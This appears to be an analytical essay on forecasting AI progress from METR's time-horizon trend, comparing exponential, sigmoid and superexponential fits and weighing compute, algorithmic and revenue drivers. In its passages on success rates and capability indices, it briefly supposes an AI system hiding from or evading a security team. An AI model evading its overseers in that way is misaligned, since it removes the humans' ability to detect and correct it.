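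In November, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested the trend by changing how METR's analysis handles human completion times. The original analysis treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because people who fail would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

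A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over five months at a doubling time of 131 days. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast as much only if the threshold is twelve doublings away. For near thresholds, an error in the level therefore matters more, provided the doubling time is off by at most 10%. The error is probably larger than that, because ErnestScribbler varied the human times but kept the same tasks. METR's change of tasks moved the doubling time by a fifth, and starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens it by another third.

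Errors that affect only one end of the scale change the slope of the trend line. If METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

Another error has the opposite effect, making the longest horizons look too long. In a March 2026 note on its method, METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. One correction for this cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes and had little effect on models before Opus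 4.5. Before correction, the horizon doubled 7.7 times between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6. Correcting the Opus 4.6 figure lengthens the average doubling time by only about 9%, although it lowers that model's horizon by about a third. METR considers the correction very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

A few tasks can also greatly affect the estimates for the most capable models. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those problems. The horizons of most other models changed by 5 to 10%.

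*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

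Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did, and most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These are mainly GPT-4-era systems, so the finding is only weak evidence against the growth of the past two years. It matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows whether the step from day-long to month-long tasks is flat, like the stretch below half an hour, or unusually steep. Data on shorter tasks cannot settle this.

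Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart appears to be a good record of general ability on its tasks, even where the horizon lengths in minutes are wrong. This makes it useful for comparing models, but less useful for judging what a model with a one-month horizon could do.

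### What a 50% success rate leaves out

METR reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate well. An employer would want a much higher success rate, and so would an AI system trying to hide from a security team, if one mistake would expose it. An attacker who can try again without penalty may accept a lower one.

Ord proposes a simple way to convert a time horizon at one success rate to a horizon at another. It assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of human-equivalent work, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The horizon at any success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The table compares this rule with METR's logistic curve, with β equal to 1, for a model with a one-hour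 50% horizon.

| | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 11% |

If the failure rate is constant, a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Closing that seventyfold gap takes about 6.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after reaching 50%. If it doubles every 131 days, the lag would be about 26 months.

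Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, a wider gap than the factor of about three that Ord's rule predicts from a constant failure rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 5.5. For Opus 4.6, the horizons were 12 hours and roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, a factor of about ten.

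Some of that tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower along its whole length, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Giving all models the same slope (β), which also predicted held-out results best, leaves Opus 4.6 with a roughly fivefold gap.

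The most likely explanation for the fivefold gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Ord allows for such differences between tasks. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the average success rate over many tasks falls more slowly than the rate for any single task, and if the failure rates follow an exponential distribution, the average is exactly the logistic curve with β equal to 1. The two columns of the table can therefore describe the same agents, the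 left column for a single kind of task and the right for a mixture.

This makes a 50% horizon a poor guide to what repeated attempts can achieve. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, an attacker with five tries would succeed 97% of the time, but if the model can never do a third of the tasks, no number of tries will take its success rate above 67%. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the model sometimes completes the dangerous task or always fails it, which an average over other tasks of the same length cannot show.

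The growth rate hardly depends on the success rate chosen to define the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

### Combining many benchmarks into one index

A composite capability index avoids the cost of timing people by combining tests that already exist. The best known is described on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it on the method of Ho and colleagues. They suppose that a model's score on a benchmark follows

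score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. On the easy benchmark, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73%. Since σ(1) is 73%, Y is one unit more capable than X. On the hard benchmark, Y scores 27% and a newer model, Z, scores 50%. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore one unit above Y's capability and equal to Z's, so Z is two units more capable than X. As old benchmarks saturate, the index can keep rising, as long as enough models take both the old tests and the new ones.

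Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount, or stretching the whole scale, would fit the scores equally well, so they set the scale by fixing WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses the same approach with different units.

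A score of 2.65 has no meaning outside the index, so the researchers looked for a way to convert scores into time horizons. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. At the fitted rate, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months. This agreement is reassuring because the fit used no human times or release dates, but it is only between two sets of tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons inferred from the index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work.

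The index also assumes that ability is a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet done well on them. What the index measures also depends on which tests people choose to write. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. A developer could raise the index by making large gains in those areas, with little change in a model's ability to persuade people or evade a security team.

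The link to a threshold is closer for research automation. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which an index can measure directly, and the figures Mowshowitz quotes from METR's assessment of the company include its progress on the Epoch index. Lewis's objection is also strongest here, because "twice as fast" means something only if a unit near the top of the scale is as large as a unit lower down. The formula makes units equal in one sense, since each shifts the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount, but it is an assumption that equal shifts correspond to equal progress in research.

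### How few independent measurements there are

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, but ended up auditing the public data instead. The audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems and 144 dated events such as releases, test results and corrections. Only seven of the systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models, whose weights are not released, had mostly stopped disclosing compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lacked an estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but none had a METR horizon in the data. Anyone who fits a curve from compute to time horizon therefore relies on seven closed models, most of them no longer near the frontier.

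METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. A flaw in METR's one set of tasks would affect all 52 results, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

The links between versions are also weak. With seven systems tested on both versions, Costa could reliably detect a stretch in METR's scale only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 such systems, more than twice the 14 that METR retested in January. Retesting that many older models would cost far less than timing people on 32-hour tasks, but developers withdraw old models, and METR has already lost access to some on its chart.

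Costa chose the 62 systems for a particular analysis, so the percentages describe that sample and probably overstate METR's share of all AI testing. Private data may also be much richer, because a developer, unlike an outside forecaster, knows how much compute each of its models used and can rerun any test on any of them.

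## Extending the curve: what the data alone can settle

To estimate when an exponential trend would reach a threshold if it continued, a forecaster counts the doublings still needed, multiplies that number by the doubling time, and adds the result to today's date.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in nine and a half months, in early September 2027. If they doubled every seven months, the rate METR published in 2025, models would reach it in 18 months, in June 2028.

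METR's earlier projection gave a later date than both for the same target. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years, by March 2030, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The same calculation gives a similar date of mid-2029, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, which is 7.4 doublings below a working month, at seven months per doubling. At that rate, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been about 8 hours instead of 27. METR changed its tasks twice in between, but changes the size of the January revision, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, would explain only part of this more than threefold gap.

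The forecast date for a one-month time horizon depends on how many hours count as a month. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extends a 6.8-month doubling time and gets a one-month horizon in November 2030, 8.8 doublings after the last model in its data, from November 2025. The essay almost certainly took a month to be 720 clock hours. Counting back 8.8 doublings from 720 hours gives about an hour and a half, while counting back from 167 working hours gives 22 minutes, far less than models could do by then. Using 167 hours would make the date 2.1 doublings earlier, or 14 months at the essay's rate of growth.

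The harder choice is which past period to extend. On its revised tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019 and 130.8 days for models since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. It forecast that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's figure for November 2026 is still 3.6 months, so that slowdown has not appeared yet.

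For a working month, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of seven makes the date nine months earlier. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which gives October 2028 with the shorter doubling time and July 2030 with the longer one.

### A test of exponential extrapolation on 53 technologies

Other technologies have much longer records than AI, and those records show how well this kind of extrapolation usually works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year in each record, they estimated the rate of improvement from the six years of costs up to then and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

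Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Without shocks, the cost would follow an exact exponential.

In a random walk, a surprising year permanently shifts the expected path of costs, whereas under an ordinary trend line, costs are expected to return to the line. If a new process makes solar modules 10% cheaper than expected this year, next year's improvement starts from that lower cost. A random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest measurement rather than the fitted line, as in the calculation at the top of this section.

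This is also why errors accumulate. A forecast τ years ahead misses τ separate shocks, whose variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, and any mistake in it grows in proportion to the distance ahead, adding K²τ²/m. The total variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.10 a year, with K = 0.15, from 33 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of about 3 in either direction, so the range runs from 12% to 109% of today's cost, which is wide for a trend that looks very steady on a chart. With only five yearly changes to estimate the drift, the range would run from 7% to 190%, even if the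 forecaster knew K exactly.

In the test, errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula assumes that shocks are independent, but they tend to come in runs, with one good year followed by another. Farmer and Lafond extended the model to allow for this. Their adjusted forecast put the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, compared with about 1% under the plain formula.

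A date forecast for AI should have the same kind of error. Dividing the error in the level by the yearly rate of growth gives the error in the date. For the fastest-improving technologies in the data, four electronic products and DNA sequencing, K ranged from about half the yearly improvement to nearly all of it. If AI time horizons behaved like these technologies, a forecaster with seven years of data would have a standard error of roughly 9 to 19 months on a date two years away. This range is only a rough guide, because time horizons have been growing far faster than sequencing costs fell, and Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks.

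AI forecasts also differ from Farmer and Lafond's in what they measure. Farmer and Lafond forecast costs, which have a fixed unit, whereas METR has had to replace its tasks as models outgrew them. Farmer and Lafond still had trouble with units for products such as television sets, which became better as well as cheaper. But a buyer knows what it means for a solar module to halve in price, while the meaning of a month-long time horizon depends on which month-long tasks a model can do.

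Their selection of technologies is a more serious limit. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 that had not improved significantly over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The test therefore measures how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to keep improving. It gives little evidence of how often promising trends stop, which is what AI forecasters most need to know.

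They also found that forecasts improved as they used more years of history, up to the 16 they tested in detail. That would be a reason to use METR's full trend since 2019 rather than the recent one. But longer histories help only if the underlying rate is fairly constant, and AI progress appears to have changed pace around 2024. It seems reasonable to use the recent rate for the next two or three doublings and to give the older rate more weight further out, when the pace has had more time to change back.

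### The plateau predicted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported an S-curve about as well as an exponential. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the sigmoid

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth in hours per month is fastest at the curve's inflection point and slows from there on. Their fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

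A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates of the horizon of o3, released seven weeks before the inflection point, range from 92 to 110 minutes. Grok 4, released a month after it, had a horizon of 110 minutes according to tdo. The ceiling must therefore be between three and four hours.

| Model | Released | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
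| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the ceiling before the paper came out. METR published the model's horizon in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported, but it is not among the 15 models. The confidence interval for its horizon began below two hours, so this result alone did not refute the curve. The Opus 4.6 result did, because the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. The largest correction METR considered possible for Opus 4.6, a 60% cut, would still leave its horizon at nearly five hours.

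Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for its training to reason step by step. The first reached its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that the second would reach its own in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

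This model's forecast held up longer, but it has also failed. METR's seven-month trend passes through about five hours in July 2026. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the product of two can at most quadruple, which limits the plateau it predicts to about 20 hours. The plateau was probably nearer 10, since the base model was well past its inflection point by then. METR measured 27 hours in November, above both figures, though on new tasks.

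The fitting method explains much of the mistake about the ceiling. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, so their fit depended almost entirely on the latest few models, which had the longest horizons. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20% adds about 750 square minutes to the total error, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds less than 0.1. The latest models' horizons happened to lie near a straight line on a linear scale. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling since 2019 counts equally. Ge and colleagues pointed out that their error comparison was unfair because the two methods optimize different quantities.

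Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. One useful result is their proof that several sigmoids with staggered starts, multiplied together, can produce long growth that looks exponential and stops after the last one levels off. A straight line on METR's chart is thus compatible with a series of breakthroughs, each of which eventually stops adding growth. In the simplified version they analysed, though, growth slows as each sigmoid levels off, while the record since 2024 shows growth speeding up. The chart can't show whether new breakthroughs will keep arriving, because that depends on what causes the growth.

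### Why a bend shows up late

Ge and colleagues found an inflection point in the past, but Kwa and colleagues had fitted a sigmoid to an earlier version of the same data and found one far in the future. Such fits are unreliable because, as METR points out, small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

When growth follows a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens as the system approaches its ceiling. If the doubling time starts at four months, it is 4.4 months when the horizon is at a tenth of the ceiling, 5.3 at a quarter and eight at a half, which is the inflection point. The growth rate has halved by then, which might seem easy to notice.

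The measurements are too few and too noisy to reliably reveal an inflection point. Suppose METR tests four new models over a year and each measured time horizon has a typical error of a factor of 1.5, roughly what METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies. If the true doubling time is four months throughout, the fitted one will fall between about 2.6 and 8.2 months in 95% of such years. A forecaster who found a doubling time of eight months therefore couldn't tell from these data whether growth had slowed or the measurements were off by chance.

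The change becomes obvious soon afterward. With a four-month initial doubling time, the horizon grows 4.5-fold in the year before the inflection point and only 1.8-fold in the year after it, whereas an exponential would grow eightfold in each. Even with noisy data, 1.8-fold growth is hard to mistake for eightfold growth, but by the end of that year the horizon has already reached 89% of its ceiling.

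The absence of a bend in the data is weak evidence that growth will continue. Suppose a forecaster thinks a nearby ceiling and steady growth are equally likely, and expects a year's data to look straight 80% of the time with a nearby ceiling and 95% without one. A straight year should lower the probability of a nearby ceiling only from 50% to 46%. That year would be practically no evidence against a ceiling a hundred times higher than today's horizon.

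Apparent slowdowns can also be misleading. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought eight-hour horizons by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Within six months, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

### Doubling times that shrink

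Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If the first doubling took four months and each later doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The table shows how many months different numbers of doublings would take for four values of this factor, again with a first doubling of four months.

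| Doublings | Factor 1 (exponential) | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 32.1 | 26.1 | 21.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 51.3 | 35.1 | 25.6 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 80 | 40 | 26.7 |

The factor hardly matters for a target 2.6 doublings away, such as the working month, where the dates differ by about five weeks. For a target 20 doublings away, they differ by four and a half years.

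Published forecasts are just as sensitive to whether each doubling of the coding time horizon gets easier or harder. The AI Futures Project's timelines model has a setting for this. With the model's other settings at their defaults, raising that factor from 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of artificial superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of inputs, built to match a 2027 scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034. The group has since moved its dates earlier because of evidence about how much AI is speeding up research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

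Its main argument for a factor below 1 is that growth must at some point become superexponential if AI systems will one day do any task that people can do, however long, with at least 80% success. Their 80% horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never becomes infinite.

The conclusion follows only if success stops depending on task length. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of human-equivalent work, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Cutting the chance to 0.1% raises the horizon to about 690 hours, and only a chance of exactly zero makes it infinite. Whether horizons accelerate therefore depends on why long tasks are hard for AI. If they require ideas that models do not yet have, a smarter model could master tasks of all lengths at once. But if the difficulty is that more steps give more chances for error, horizons grow only as fast as error rates fall. METR's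 long tasks have more steps and also need harder ideas, so its data mix the two causes.

Cotra suggests the scale might also run out because very long projects usually consist of shorter ones. A team of agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs an overall view could itself be a two-month task. But it might work for many software projects, and for those the number of hours would stop being a useful limit well before it became infinite.

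The evidence for superexponential growth depends heavily on the measure. METR found that an exponential fitted its March 2025 data much better than a hyperbola, the simplest curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* repeated the comparison using data on models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 as unreliable. On METR's 50% horizon the two curves were nearly tied, with 0.55 of the statistical support going to the exponential and 0.45 to the hyperbola, after a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter.

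The author then measured the longest task on which a model was still more reliable than METR's human testers. For GPT-5 that was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the hyperbola had 0.99 of the support. The horizon can be infinite because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate starts higher than theirs and falls no faster, the model stays ahead at every length.

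Under the hyperbolic forecast, models would overtake METR's testers on tasks of every length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if better-motivated people could do 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% that METR's fit implied. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. This broadly fits the forecast but doesn't confirm the hyperbola, because other fast curves would also have crossed the human level at about that time. The forecast's author also found that the result changed with the choice of data points.

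At least one early superexponential forecast was much too fast. A commenter on tdo's page noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year. According to The Decoder, the leader at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, just over three doublings short. This counts against that particular curve, but a superexponential with a factor closer to 1 would have looked almost the same as an exponential over so short a period.

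### Four curves through the same points

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, is the most direct test of the rival shapes. It uses a model from educational testing that estimates every AI system's ability and every task's difficulty together, and it fits four curves for how ability changes over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and quadratic growth makes the horizon superexponential. A power law can make the horizon grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve makes it level off.

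All four curves fitted METR's revised data about equally well, but they gave dates that were far apart. The author compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit, and the total scores differed by about six points on a logarithmic scale. Including older models, back to 2019, narrowed the difference to about three points, though no smooth curve fitted the change of pace around 2024 well.

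| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon, mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
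| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year target comes from the AI Futures Project's modelling of fully automated programming. The exponential and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve had the right shape, which leaves out uncertainty about the shape. The intervals are also too narrow because, as the author acknowledges, the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

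The exponential's doubling time was 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. At that rate, a one-month horizon in September 2028 implies a January 2026 horizon of about four hours if a month means 720 clock hours, or about one hour if it means 167 working hours. The best models in January 2026 had horizons of about five hours, so this analysis also appears to use clock hours. Using a working month would make its exponential date about nine months earlier, around December 2027, which is close to the September 2027 date from METR's latest figures.

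The held-out results come from the same period as the rest of the data, so they can test whether a curve fits that period adequately, which all four do, but not whether it predicts what happens afterward. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the estimated date stayed close to the one the author had assumed at the start.

The fitted power law leaned toward acceleration, and the author saw no support in it for growth slower than exponential. That is modest evidence for superexponential growth, but it is weakened by the possibility that the pace jumped once, when reasoning models arrived, and growth then continued at a steady exponential rate. Such a jump would also make a smooth curve bend upward. A METR researcher who commented on the post guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019.

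Requiring a higher success rate also delays the dates, by an amount that depends on how the rate is defined. Under exponential growth, requiring 80% success on a month-long task of average difficulty delays the date by five months, to February 2029. Requiring an average of 80% across all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones, delays it by 25 months, to October 2030. That delay is longer than the ten months between the exponential and quadratic forecasts. The METR researcher disputed the second calculation, which gave the latest model an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes by METR's own method. The two estimates differ by three doublings, or 13 months at the fitted rate.

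## Judging whether the causes of growth will last

Curves that fit METR's record equally well can give dates years apart, so a forecaster has to choose between them by asking what causes the growth. Developers get more capable models by using more computing power (compute), finding methods that need less of it, and adding new kinds of training. All of these cost money, and they could weaken at different times.

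### How fast the inputs are growing

Analysts often combine compute and better methods into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the computing power used in training runs also grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and efficiency would account for about two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

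Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Outside analysts have therefore probably credited compute with some gains that came from better methods.

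On these figures, if training compute stopped growing, the doubling time of effective compute would lengthen only from 3.1 months to 4.6. This assumes efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The rate of efficiency improvement is also uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. If efficiency only doubled each year, growth in compute would contribute more than efficiency.

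Revenue pays for much of the compute, and it was growing faster each year until at least spring 2026. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth did. OpenAI's growth has since slowed. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) relays a report that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

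New kinds of training have no standard growth rate, but comparing two OpenAI models gives an idea of how much they can add. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Frontier scores on the index have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress.

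### The case that growth will slow

Spending on AI hardware can't double every year for long. If companies spent $1 trillion a year and doubled that annually, they would be spending $32 trillion after five years, about a quarter of what the world economy now produces. A one-gigawatt data centre uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so if its power use doubled five times, it would need 32 reactors. More efficient chips would delay these limits, but chip factories and power plants take years to build.

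Reaching such a limit would slow growth without stopping it. If the industry doubled its stock of chips one year and then kept adding the same number each year, the stock would grow by half the next year and by a third the year after. This would somewhat delay a threshold one or two doublings away, but might put a threshold ten doublings away out of reach for decades. Chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023, but measured progress has not yet slowed. This is evidence against compute being the only driver, although slower sales take time to affect the total stock of chips.

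A different objection is that each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, much like Moore's law for computer chips. He also argued that better text prediction is not the same as comprehension. The trend he doubted has continued for more than four years, though developers have supplemented scaling with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

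Ord's argument in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) works even if the scaling laws hold. In a well-known early version of the laws, a model's loss L falls with compute C as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Progress can still be rapid as long as inputs keep growing exponentially and small reductions in loss bring large gains in ability. But progress from scaling alone would soon slow if spending levelled off.

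Reinforcement learning could also have given developers a one-off gain, because they started by spending so little on it. If it takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. The first two increases are easy to afford, but after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

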